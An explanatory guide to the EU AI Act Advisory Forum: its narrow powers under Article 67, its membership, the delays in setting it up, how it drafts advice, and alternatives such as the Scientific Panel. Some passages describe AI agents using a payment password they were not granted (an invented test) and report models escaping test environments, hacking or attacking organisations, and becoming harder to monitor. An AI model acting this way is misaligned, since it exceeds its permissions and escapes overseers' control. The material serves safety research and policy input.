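# The EU AI Act Advisory Forum as a route for technical input from stakeholders

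## What the Forum is and what it may do

The Advisory Forum is a body of stakeholders that advises the European Commission and the AI Board on the European Union's AI Act. Its members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, and the Commission named the first 174 on 1 June 2026. The Forum is one possible way for safety researchers to get technical advice to the officials who apply the Act. Its usefulness for this depends first on its legal powers, which are narrow. It gives advice mostly on request, and the Commission must consult it on two kinds of decision.

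The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain products that EU law already regulates, or if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification. Providers of high-risk systems must meet rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra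 duties because these models can pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

The Commission, the EU's executive, issues the guidelines and detailed rules that the Act calls for. Its AI Office implements the Act and enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates how the Act is applied across the Union. The Scientific Panel consists of sixty independent experts who advise mainly on general-purpose AI, and the Commission lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among the Panel's core tasks. The Forum has a broader and looser role, bringing in the views of the people and organisations that the Act affects, on any aspect of the Act.

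### What Article 67 sets up

Nearly all the law on the Forum is in the ten short paragraphs of Article 67, which the European Commission's *Article 67* page reproduces in full. Under the first paragraph, the Forum's purpose is to provide technical expertise, advise the AI Board and the Commission, and contribute to their tasks under the Act.

The second paragraph requires membership to balance commercial against non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small and medium-sized enterprises against other companies. The article sets no quotas and does not divide the non-commercial side further, so the law reserves no seats for technical safety research or for other fields such as consumer protection and digital rights. A safety organisation competes for a place as part of civil society or academia.

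The Commission, one of the two bodies the Forum advises, appoints the members from among stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI". Members serve for two years. The article allows an extension "by up to no more than four years", which could mean four extra years or four in total. The Commission has adopted the shorter reading, describing terms as "renewable once" in its own account of the Forum. *The Advisory Forum* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also gives four years as the maximum.

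Five institutions are permanent members and need no appointment. Two are EU agencies, the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and ENISA, which deals with cybersecurity. The other three are Europe's official standards organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, the standards institute for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards that will turn the AI Act's general wording into detailed specifications, so a researcher with a seat on the Forum meets the organisations responsible for them. Both are also present when the Commission consults the Forum about what to ask of them.

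The Forum sets its own rules of procedure, which its members adopted on 16 November 2026. The members elect two co-chairs for two-year terms, renewable once, under the same balance rule that governs the membership. The Forum must meet at least twice a year. It may invite outside experts and other stakeholders to its meetings, which gives a researcher without a seat some chance of presenting a finding there. It may also set up standing or temporary sub-groups to examine specific questions, and it must prepare a public annual report on its activities.

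Two other texts cover the Forum, but neither can override Article 67. The first is recital 150, which ai-act-law.eu lists as the recital on the Forum's establishment. Recitals explain a regulation but aren't binding. The second is the Forum's terms of reference, which rank below the regulation. The Commission keeps them in its Register of Expert Groups, and they are worth reading for anyone thinking of applying.

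### Advice on request

The main limit on the Forum is in Article 67, paragraph 8, which lets it write opinions, recommendations and other contributions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article has no similar wording about the Forum acting on its own initiative, so it is unclear whether the Forum can choose its subjects.

On a strict reading, the Forum cannot write the kinds of documents listed in paragraph 8 unless it receives a request. That condition would be pointless if the Forum could write them whenever it liked, and the European Commission repeats it when describing what it expects of members. A looser reading starts from paragraph 1, which gives the Forum the task of advising without any condition, and paragraph 9, which lets it create a sub-group without anyone's permission. The strict reading seems better for formal opinions, but the looser one shows how much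 the Forum can do before it needs a request.

Suppose several members want the Forum to advise on how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Article 67 does not stop them from raising the subject at a meeting, forming a sub-group to study it, or having a co-chair suggest that the Commission ask for an opinion. But unless the Commission or the AI Board requests one, the sub-group's work has no clear route to becoming an opinion of the Forum. Members can still publish the same analysis under their own names, as they could without a seat on the Forum.

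The annual report is a partial way around this. It is the only document the Forum must produce whether or not anyone asks, and the only one that must be public. Article 67 doesn't set a format or length for it. A sub-group's study is one of the Forum's activities, so its findings would seem to belong in the report. The members can choose to use the report that way or treat it as a list of meetings.

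Article 67 does not require anyone to reply to the Forum's advice, to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, or even to publish an opinion that the Commission requested. The omission is significant because EU lawmakers have imposed similar duties elsewhere. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council obliged the Commission to take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion when it assesses whether a code of practice is adequate. They set a stronger duty for requests from national market surveillance authorities. When one of these authorities asks the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement, the AI Office has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not.

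Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, the AI Board may also invite representatives of the Forum to its sub-groups as observers, "where appropriate". This could be valuable because member states discuss how to apply the Act in those sub-groups, but the Forum has no right to attend.

### Where the Commission must consult the Forum

Articles 40 and 41, by contrast, require the Commission to consult the Forum. Both articles concern the technical detail that safety researchers tend to care about.

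Article 40 deals with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. The Commission prepares a standardisation request and sends it to the standards organisations, which may accept or refuse it. If they accept, experts write the standard. For the AI Act, they do this in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission then checks the finished standard against its request and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From that point, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this puts the burden on public authorities to prove otherwise.

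The Forum takes part in the first of these steps. When the Commission prepares a request, it must consult the AI Board and "relevant stakeholders, including the advisory forum", according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. Under the recital on standards, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, the Commission should consult both bodies "in order to collect relevant expertise", a modest aim. So the Forum can argue that a request omits a topic or that its requirements are too vague. It has no formal part in the drafting that follows, when JTC 21 decides what a provider has to measure and document.

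Article 41 gives the Forum a better position, on paper, than Article 40 does. It covers common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the conditions. The Commission must already have requested a standard, and the standards organisations must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from what was requested, or dealt too weakly with fundamental rights. There must also be no published standard on the subject and none likely within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Forum "when drafting the common specifications", so the Forum is consulted on the requirements themselves, whereas Article 40 provides for consultation only on the request for a standard. The specifications are also harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider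 that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The Commission adopts common specifications through the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft and the Forum has no vote or veto.

The larger problem with Article 41 is that the Commission has shown little wish to use it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reported that officials had told EU lawmakers they lacked the time and resources for common specifications, even though the standards were running late. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, the Commission preferred non-binding guidelines as a fallback. That choice makes a considerable difference to the Forum, because the Commission's duty to consult it under Article 41 does not apply to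 guidelines. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to involve the AI Board when it issues guidelines under the Act, but the new wording does not mention the Forum. Common specifications remain possible, though, and a recital of the Omnibus still lists them among the aids that companies need in good time.

The Commission issued its main standardisation request for high-risk systems without consulting the Forum, which shows how little a duty to consult can secure. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), dated 23 June 2025, asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. It replaced a 2023 request on which work was already under way. According to the decision, the Commission had consulted the standards organisations, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and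 the AI Board. It could not consult the Forum, which had no members for another eleven months. A single recital leaves open "the need for consultation" once the Forum exists but gives no date or form for it.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They adopted the standard on quality management systems on 12 July 2026, six weeks after the Commission named the Forum's members (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). The Forum could still comment on the standardisation request, but the standards organisations have already completed part of the requested work.

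Future standardisation requests are a better prospect, and the Omnibus requires one. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Omnibus was published as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. The Omnibus left Articles 41 and 67 unchanged, but it amended Article 40(2) to require the Commission to ask, without undue delay, for standards or similar documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law at the same time. The same paragraph requires the Commission to consult the Forum when preparing any standardisation request, so on a natural reading that duty applies to this one too. The subject will interest medical device makers more than most people who study frontier models.

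Those people would care more about standards for general-purpose AI models, which Article 40 also covers, but they may have to wait a long time. In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission first wanted to test the Code of Practice, the voluntary code through which providers of these models can show that they meet their duties. Under that plan, companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The first members' terms end in mid-2028, or mid-2030 if the Commission renews them, so some members may leave before the Commission has any request on general-purpose models to show them.

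## Getting a seat, and who has one

The Commission filled the Forum through a single open call, which ran from 17 July to 14 September 2025 and drew more than 700 applications. It announced 174 members on 1 June 2026, so at most one applicant in four won a seat. The Forum also has five permanent members, as FRA (2026) noted before the first meeting, for a total of 179.

### What the Commission looked for

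The call seems to have been for organisations, or at least for people who work in one. CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025) reports that the Commission invited organisations with a proven track record in AI-related fields. *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), from the construction-technology network ECTP, describes the applicants as "experts from organisations" with such a record. The summary in MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025) mentions experts with a strong track record, but no requirement that they belong to an organisation.

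The appointments don't fully settle whether a seat belongs to a person or an institution. Luleå University of Technology (2026) announced that one of its professors, George Nikolakopoulos, had joined as an "individual expert member", but it also described the seat as the university's own. At Tübingen, the seat belongs to an institute for AI and law and is represented by the researcher Kristof Meding, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). The distinction could matter when somebody changes jobs, because an institute can presumably send a replacement, whereas an individual expert's seat may leave with the expert. A researcher with no institution can't be sure of being eligible.

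Luleå also says the Commission assessed applicants' expertise, professional achievements, leadership experience and capacity to contribute to the Forum's objectives. The Commission then wanted the group as a whole to have a balance of interests, regions and genders. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) adds that it sought a spread of expertise, including specialists in AI literacy, general-purpose AI and the sectors the Act covers. A good applicant could therefore be turned down because the Commission already had several like it.

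Location may also have affected selection. The Czech Republic has one member, according to Brejlová's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, and so does Hungary, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Our UNESCO Chair Among the European Commission’s AI Advisors* (2026). If the 174 seats were spread evenly over the 27 member states, each would have about six. Applicants from countries with a single member might have an advantage next time, although the low numbers could also mean that few Czechs and Hungarians applied.

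### The delay

The Commission named the members eight and a half months after the deadline. On 29 April 2026, before it had done so, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. They included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which published the letter (ECNL, 2026). They complained that they had asked the AI Office several times for a timeline without getting enough information. They wanted the Office to prioritise setting up the Forum, and to make it easier for civil society to take part in applying the Act in other ways too.

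Their main grievance was that work on the Act was going ahead without the Forum. They wrote that discussions on prohibited practices, which systems count as high-risk, and fundamental rights obligations were taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, so an outside group needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of its institutions to have any say. The digital rights network EDRi, which also signed, made the same complaint about the Omnibus. According to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), discussion of that law had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group made up mostly of industry representatives.

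The signatories had a fair complaint about access but a weaker one about law, because the Commission is not required to consult the Forum on any of the subjects they named. They also acknowledged that the AI Office had held ad hoc consultations with public-interest groups. But they lacked a regular place to meet both officials and companies, and to hear what the companies were asking for.

The Forum's clearest missed opportunity was the Omnibus, which changed when the high-risk rules apply, partly because the standards were late. The Forum brings together the standards organisations, the companies that must comply and the groups that wanted the rules sooner, but lawmakers had finished negotiating by the time it first met, on 19 June 2026. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI and a new member of the Forum, said in its press release (ALLAI, 2026) that this was "the worst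 time to loosen the reins".

The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It named the members less than five weeks later, but the selection from 700 applications was probably well advanced when the letter was sent, so the letter may have made little difference. Signing it did not rule organisations out, since ECNL and another signatory, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, both won seats.

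### Who the members are

The Commission keeps the official list of members in its Register of Expert Groups. Brejlová, writing for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, named many of the best-known members, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. IBM, Qualcomm, Bosch and Philips also have seats, as do several industry associations, including DigitalEurope for the technology sector, BDI for German industry and ACEA for carmakers. Canada's National Research Council is an observer.

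Smaller companies also have seats, such as Starkdata, a Portuguese firm that sells predictive analytics. The academic members include a robotics professor from Luleå, a UNESCO Chair on digital learning platforms in Hungary, and Slovakia's Kempelen Institute, which does AI research. Civil society members include ECNL and CDT Europe, which work on human rights. Open Future, a non-profit, has appointed Zuzanna Warso to represent it (Open Future, 2026).

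It is unclear whether any organisation devoted mainly to frontier AI safety has a seat. The members named above do not include one, but they are only about two dozen of the 174, and the rest would have to be checked one by one in the register. At least one such organisation has someone on the Scientific Panel instead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in the United States announced that its research scientist Mantas Mazeika had joined the Panel (CAIS, 2026). The Panel's work on evaluation methods and systemic risk is closer to what CAIS does than the Forum's work is. An institution can also be involved in both bodies, as Tübingen is. Michèle Finck sits on the Panel, and the institute has a seat on the Forum.

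The Forum has access to people who understand frontier models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their own safety researchers. It may lack people who understand these models and do not work for a company that sells them. An independent safety organisation's best argument for its own application is probably that it could help fill this gap.

### Whether the membership is balanced

ECNL thinks the Commission has given civil society too few seats. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 of the 174 members (21%) as representing registered non-profits, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest.

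The conclusion doesn't follow from the count, because many registered non-profits are not rights or public-interest groups. Trade associations are often non-profits in law, even when all their members are companies. If ECNL's 36 include some trade associations, rights and public-interest groups have less than a fifth of the seats, and ECNL has understated its case. Many European universities are public bodies, so a count of registered non-profits might miss them, although most people would call them non-commercial. ECNL does not explain how it treated either group.

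It is unclear how to count such members under the Act's balance rule, because Article 67 does not define commercial and non-commercial interests. Recital 150, which appears in Springlex's *Article 67 Advisory forum* (2024), lists academia and civil society separately and places the "social partners" (employers' organisations and trade unions) within civil society. An employers' federation could therefore count as civil society under the recital and as a commercial interest under the article.

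If balance means an even split, non-commercial members would need 87 of the 174 seats. If all of ECNL's 36 are non-commercial, universities and other public bodies would have to supply the other 51, or 29% of the membership. That is possible if the forum recruited widely among universities, but the Commission's announcements gave no breakdown to confirm it. Each trade association among the 36 would add one to the 51.

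Article 67 also calls for a balanced selection from five groups: industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises, civil society and academia. Equal shares would give each group about 35 of the 174 seats, close to the 36 that non-profits hold, which ECNL considers too low. The Act does not require equal shares, and they would leave non-commercial members in a minority because three of the five groups are commercial. Still, the number of non-profit seats alone does not show that the Commission broke the rule. To show that, someone would have to classify all 174 members and find that the commercial ones clearly outnumber the rest.

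ECNL has a stronger point about how the Forum will work in practice. Rights groups will need allies among the academics, who have no particular reason to vote together. A roboticist who wants lighter rules for research and a lawyer who wants stricter rules for policing would both count as non-commercial members. Members are also unpaid, which is easier for a company with a policy department than for a charity with four staff. The signatories of the April letter had already warned that civil society organisations and many academics were short of secure funding and needed predictable timetables to keep staff available.

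### What to put in an application, and what a seat costs

The Commission's criteria favour applications that put forward one named person backed by an organisation. A safety organisation could choose someone who has published model evaluations, worked on testing methods or helped write standards. Connecting that record to the Forum's subjects helps, and the Commission says these include standardisation and the difficulties of putting the Act into practice. General-purpose AI was among the specialisms the Commission wanted in 2025, so expertise in frontier models is relevant even though the Scientific Panel also covers general-purpose AI.

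Experience of EU policy helps but may not be essential. Muller had been a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI and had worked on the subject for almost ten years, but Luleå credits its seat to its research in AI, robotics and autonomous systems.

Small organisations should take the "capacity to contribute" criterion most seriously, because the Commission expects members to attend plenary meetings, join sub-groups and write. The Commission has published no estimate of the time this takes, but a rough estimate is 22 days a year, about a tenth of a full-time job. Two plenary meetings, with a day of preparation for each, would take four days. A sub-group would take another 18 if it met for half a day every month and each member spent a day reading and drafting between meetings. A member who led the drafting would spend more time. A member who only attended the plenaries would spend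 far less, but would probably have little effect on the text of any opinion.

Membership need not involve much travel. The second meeting was hybrid, as the European Commission reported in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026), so members could join remotely. But they did part of their work in breakout groups, and informal conversation with officials is easier in Brussels than online.

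### Taking part without a seat

The easiest way to take part without a seat is through an organisation that has one. Eurosmart, a digital security association, sends Stéphane Gentric, chief AI scientist at the identity technology company IDEMIA, and has set up a task force so that its other members can contribute to its positions. Lukáš Benzl, head of the Czech AI association and the forum's only Czech member, said in a LinkedIn post that he would represent the association's members and the wider Czech AI sector. A researcher whose employer belongs to such an organisation can ask to join its working group.

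Independent safety researchers may find ECNL more useful. It coordinates human rights organisations and public-interest researchers who work on the Forum, and it sent the Commission recommendations on their behalf for the rules of procedure. CDT Europe is another obvious contact, since its deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, is now one of the Forum's two co-chairs. Neither is a frontier safety organisation, so a researcher would have to explain to people mainly concerned with fundamental rights why, say, a flaw in a test for dangerous capabilities matters. A two-page note with proposed wording is more likely to get the point across to them than a technical paper.

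An outside researcher might also be invited to speak at a Forum meeting. In November 2026, the chair of the AI Board and the chair and vice-chair of the Scientific Panel came to describe the Board and the Panel, rather than to present a research result. A researcher who wants an invitation would do best to approach a member or co-chair with a finding relevant to something the Forum is already discussing.

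Observer status looks harder to get. The AI Office, not the Forum, decides whom to invite. The only observer so far is Canada's National Research Council, a government body. The Commission says the Office may invite others, but a small non-profit can't count on being one of them.

### When the next places may open

The first members' terms end around June 2028. The first selection took ten and a half months from the opening of the call to the announcement. If the next takes as long, the Commission would have to open the next call by about July 2027 to avoid a gap. The July 2027 date is inferred from the first selection, and a faster procedure could start in early 2028.

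The Commission could also renew most of the current members until mid-2030 and offer few new places. Under the longer reading of Article 67(4), which the Commission has not adopted, they could stay until mid-2032.

The 2025 call was open for 59 days, most of them in the summer holidays. An organisation that waits for the next call before choosing its candidate may have to get board approval in August. It would be safer to have the candidate, the evidence and the budget for staff time ready by June 2027.

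## How advice is made, and where it can fail

As of early December 2026, the Forum does not appear to have issued a formal opinion. It has met twice, elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure. The AI Office has named AI companions and AI agents as subjects on which it may ask for advice. Agents are the more promising subject for most safety researchers. These agents carry out tasks on their own, with tools such as a browser or an email account, and sometimes do things that nobody authorised.

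### The first two meetings

The first meeting took place online on 19 June 2026. Dantas, who sits on the Forum for the Portuguese technology cooperative coop.tech, describes it in detail in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office set the agenda and ran the meeting. The morning was mostly introductory, and the afternoon dealt with the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026*, the Commission also presented a draft code on labelling AI-generated content and asked for first reactions on standardisation. So the Commission sought the Forum's views on guidelines even though the Act does not require it to.

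Dantas's main complaint was about the election of the co-chairs. The AI Office asked members for nominations before they had approved any rules of procedure, saying it wanted to move fast. Members had to put themselves forward, or back someone else, without knowing who else would stand. Dantas thought this would split the vote and might leave one side without a good candidate.

The members elected the co-chairs at the second meeting, on 16 November, in Brussels and online. They chose Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of the analytics firm Starkdata, for the commercial side. Dantas had reported in June that the co-chairs would have to differ in gender and nationality. Both winners are women, so the gender rule was apparently dropped or relaxed before the vote. The co-chairs will lead the Forum and represent its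 views for two years.

The AI Office had opened the meeting by briefing members on its enforcement work, its support for innovation, the EU KIDS Act and an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The meeting also included a discussion of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research and development. The AI Board discussed the same four subjects two days later, so Forum members are hearing about frontier AI at about the same time as the member states.

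In the last part of the meeting, the AI Office presented "possible work streams" on which it wanted advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends or partners) or AI agents, along with the Forum's future work. The groups reported their main conclusions to the full meeting, but the European Commission left them out of its published account.

The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that Lázaro Cabrera presented the Forum to the AI Board on 18 November. The presentation introduced the Forum and did not deliver advice, but it was useful because the Board can also request opinions and now knows whom to ask. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027, under new rules that provide for an elected chair.

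### From a request to an opinion

A formal opinion starts with a request from the Commission or the AI Board. The work streams on companions and agents have not reached that stage. The AI Office has said what it would like advice about, but it has not published a deadline or a question for the Forum to answer.

After a request, a sub-group would probably do most of the work, since 174 people can't draft a text together. It is unclear who chooses a sub-group's members, who writes the first draft, or whether each sub-group must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. In July, ECNL raised the make-up of working groups and the voting system as open questions. The rules of procedure may have settled both in November, but the Commission's account of the meeting doesn't include the text of the rules and describes them only as a framework for the Forum's work and decisions.

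The Forum would then need to approve the draft. It is not known what majority this requires, whether members can approve a text in writing between meetings, or whether those who disagree can attach a minority view. The last point matters most to a researcher with an unpopular finding, because a minority view could bring the finding to the Commission even if most members voted against it.

Until the Forum's rules are public, the best guide may be the Commission's standard rules of procedure for expert groups. The European Artificial Intelligence Board cited them as a basis for its own first rules. The Forum may have started from them too, which any of its members can check.

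Infrequent meetings could be a serious constraint. The first two were 150 days apart. If the Forum keeps to that pace, it will meet three more times before the first members' terms end, in mid-April 2027, September 2027 and February 2028. If members can approve opinions only at full meetings, a sub-group that misses the April meeting would have to wait five months for the next one.

Once the Forum approves an opinion, the co-chairs would presumably send it to whichever body asked for it. Nobody has to publish the opinion, and the annual report could list its title without its contents. A researcher who has contributed should therefore ask early whether the Forum will publish the full text.

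### An illustration: agents that exceed their permissions

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher gives four commercial AI agents a set of office tasks, such as booking a trip, and tells them to use only the user's calendar and email. During the tasks, the agents come across a file that contains the password to a payments account. They use the password in 36 of 400 runs (9%). Each agent has 100 runs, and the worst uses it in 17 of them and the best in 2. The researcher then repeats the test with software that asks the user to confirm every new login, and the total falls to 4 in 400.

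The researcher first needs a member who will take this up. The Register of Expert Groups lists all members, but a few are obvious choices. ALLAI, whose president Catelijne Muller is a member, named AI agents among the developments that call for the expertise of all stakeholders. Karolina Iwanska is ECNL's member. Dantas, who writes publicly about the Forum, has argued that AI companies can restrict what their models do when they want to, and would probably welcome evidence on how well restrictions work. The best question to ask any of them is which group they joined on 16 November, because someone who chose the agents group will know what the AI Office wanted to find out.

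The researcher next needs to connect the result to a question that the AI Office has already asked, and the work stream on agents is the natural choice. The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their models breached containment, and about what the companies changed afterwards, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Those cases are close to the researcher's subject, but they involve models getting out of the environment meant to confine them, whereas these agents misused a password during ordinary office work. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The test is relevant to that only if the agents also hid what they did. Readers could easily dismiss a note that blurred these differences.

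The draft guidelines that the Forum discussed in June may offer a better connection. By Dantas's account, paragraph 12 treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit or exclude the high-risk uses. Suppose a provider simply instructs its agent not to screen job applicants. If agents ignore one kind of instruction in 9% of runs, one can reasonably ask whether an instruction alone counts as a genuine exclusion. This is a precise question that the guidelines have to deal with, but the researcher would need another test to answer it, because using a stray password and screening applicants are different things.

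The note can be short. It should describe the set-up in one paragraph and give the results for each agent, because an average of 9% would not show the gap between 2% and 17%. It should state the limits on the first page. The researcher tested only four agents on one kind of task, with fake accounts, and the agents might have behaved differently if they had recognised the test. New versions may also make the figures outdated within months. The note could then propose wording such as this: "Before release, the provider should measure how often the agent uses access that the user has not granted, and report the number of runs, the number of violations and the safeguards in place."

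It would be wise to send the results to the four developers first. Some of them may have seats on the Forum, and a flaw in the method is much less damaging if they find it before the sub-group meets.

If the AI Office then requests advice on agents, the member can join the sub-group and suggest inviting the researcher to speak, if the rules of procedure allow guests there. After that, the researcher mostly needs to compare each draft with the note, checking that the draft still asks providers both to measure something and to report the figures. The researcher should also publish the note, with a date, so that officials can cite it whatever happens to the opinion.

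### Where advice can fail

The request may never come, because the AI Office could choose companions instead of agents, or drop both. If members again discuss agents in groups but leave the meeting without a question, a deadline or a sub-group, that would be a warning sign. A researcher could reasonably wait until the next full meeting, probably in April 2027, and then take the result elsewhere if there is still no request.

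A request can also come too late to matter. In the Forum's first year, the Commission appointed the members too late for them to advise on the Omnibus. ECNL says the delay also kept structured input out of the guidelines on prohibited practices and high-risk systems. This slightly overstates the effect on the high-risk guidelines, which the Forum discussed in draft on 19 June. A stakeholder consultation on them stayed open until 23 July, so members had about five weeks to send written comments. They had less chance to shape the labelling code, which they saw in draft in June. About 190 organisations signed the finished code before the labelling duties took effect that summer. The simplest check is to ask what decision the advice is for and when the Commission will take it. Once officials have closed the public consultation on a text, they are unlikely to reopen its main points for the Forum.

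Compromise can weaken even a well-timed opinion. The Forum's members include companies that sell agents and groups that want tighter rules for them, and they already disagree about paragraph 12. Dantas says the large model providers argue that the paragraph would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, but thinks they have misread it. The two sides might agree only that the guidelines should be clear. In the invented case, the request for the number of runs and violations might become a call for "appropriate testing", which a provider could meet with almost any test. If figures and named methods start to disappear between drafts, a researcher should ask the member to defend the one sentence that requires providers to report the figures, and to give up the rest if necessary. If the rules allow minority views, the member can attach the full version.

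Another problem is that the best-staffed members may do most of the writing. Members are unpaid, but as Dantas points out, a company's representative is "on the clock", with a team and a budget. Dantas counts eight American organisations on the industry side, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Their staff know better than most people how agents handle permissions, so their drafts could be technically good, but they would also be helping to decide which tests their own products must pass. The election of the co-chairs went better than Dantas had feared, since the non-commercial side got an experienced policy lawyer and the commercial side chose someone from a smaller firm, but it doesn't settle who will draft in the sub-groups. If the same few companies keep producing the first draft and everyone else gets a week to comment, small organisations will mostly be correcting other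 people's text. The easiest way to avoid this is to offer a finished paragraph before drafting starts.

Finally, the Forum could deliver good advice on time and hear nothing back. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that its departments remain "fully independent" in how they assess experts' views. It was referring to expert groups in general, including advisory groups with a similar role that EU lawmakers had created. It also counted around 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups, so the Forum competes with many others for officials' attention. If the Commission doesn't respond, members can compare its final text with their opinion. Matching wording would suggest that the advice had some effect, although the Commission might have got the same idea from somebody else.

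ECNL worries more broadly that the Commission will treat the Forum as "box-ticking", consulting people for show without using what they say. ECNL wrote this in July, before the second meeting, and the AI Office has since given some grounds for optimism. It chose two current subjects, said it wanted advice on them, and asked members about the Forum's future work. The Commission had also said from the start that it wanted help with standardisation and with problems in applying the Act. But discussion groups are easy to organise and commit the AI Office to nothing. A written request for advice on agents, early enough to affect a decision, would be much better evidence that it means to use the Forum.

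## Other ways to reach the AI Office, and when to use them

A researcher with a finding about a frontier model should usually take it to the Scientific Panel before the Forum. The Panel has powers over general-purpose models that the Forum lacks, and the AI Office has already used the Panel's questions in requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Standards committees are a good place to contribute test methods for high-risk systems, but they take far more time. The Code of Practice matters a great deal for frontier models, though outsiders currently have little chance of changing it. Public consultations take the least effort and are best for pointing out a fault in a draft.

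### The Scientific Panel

The Panel is not accepting applications. The Commission took applications until 14 September 2025 and appointed all sixty experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Their terms last two years and are renewable, so new places may not open before mid-2028.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Panel's experts to sit in a personal capacity and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An OpenAI employee can therefore represent the company on the Forum but can't join the Panel. At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else. Eleven of the current experts come from other countries, including Yoshua Bengio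 from Canada and Adam Gleave from the United Kingdom.

Contacting a member of the Panel takes little effort. The European Commission publishes the full list, with biographies and declarations of interest, so a researcher can look for someone who works on the same problem. The experts have signed confidentiality declarations, so they may be unable to say what they did with a finding. The Panel can also hear stakeholders, since artificialintelligenceact.eu lists records of such hearings among the published documents.

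The Panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority (31 votes if all 60 places are filled) and must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and ask for changes.

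With the support of twenty members, a third of the Panel, the expert leading a task can take a smaller step and ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The AI Office may refuse, for instance if it thinks the request is disproportionate or the data insecure. The Panel can take either step without being asked for advice, whereas the Forum can issue formal opinions only on request.

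The Panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. Its documented effect so far stems from two incidents in the summer of 2026: OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By late August, the Commission had already sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 9 October, the Panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

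Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission. The AI Office asked the companies about the breaches of containment and the changes made afterwards, and whether the EU had been affected.

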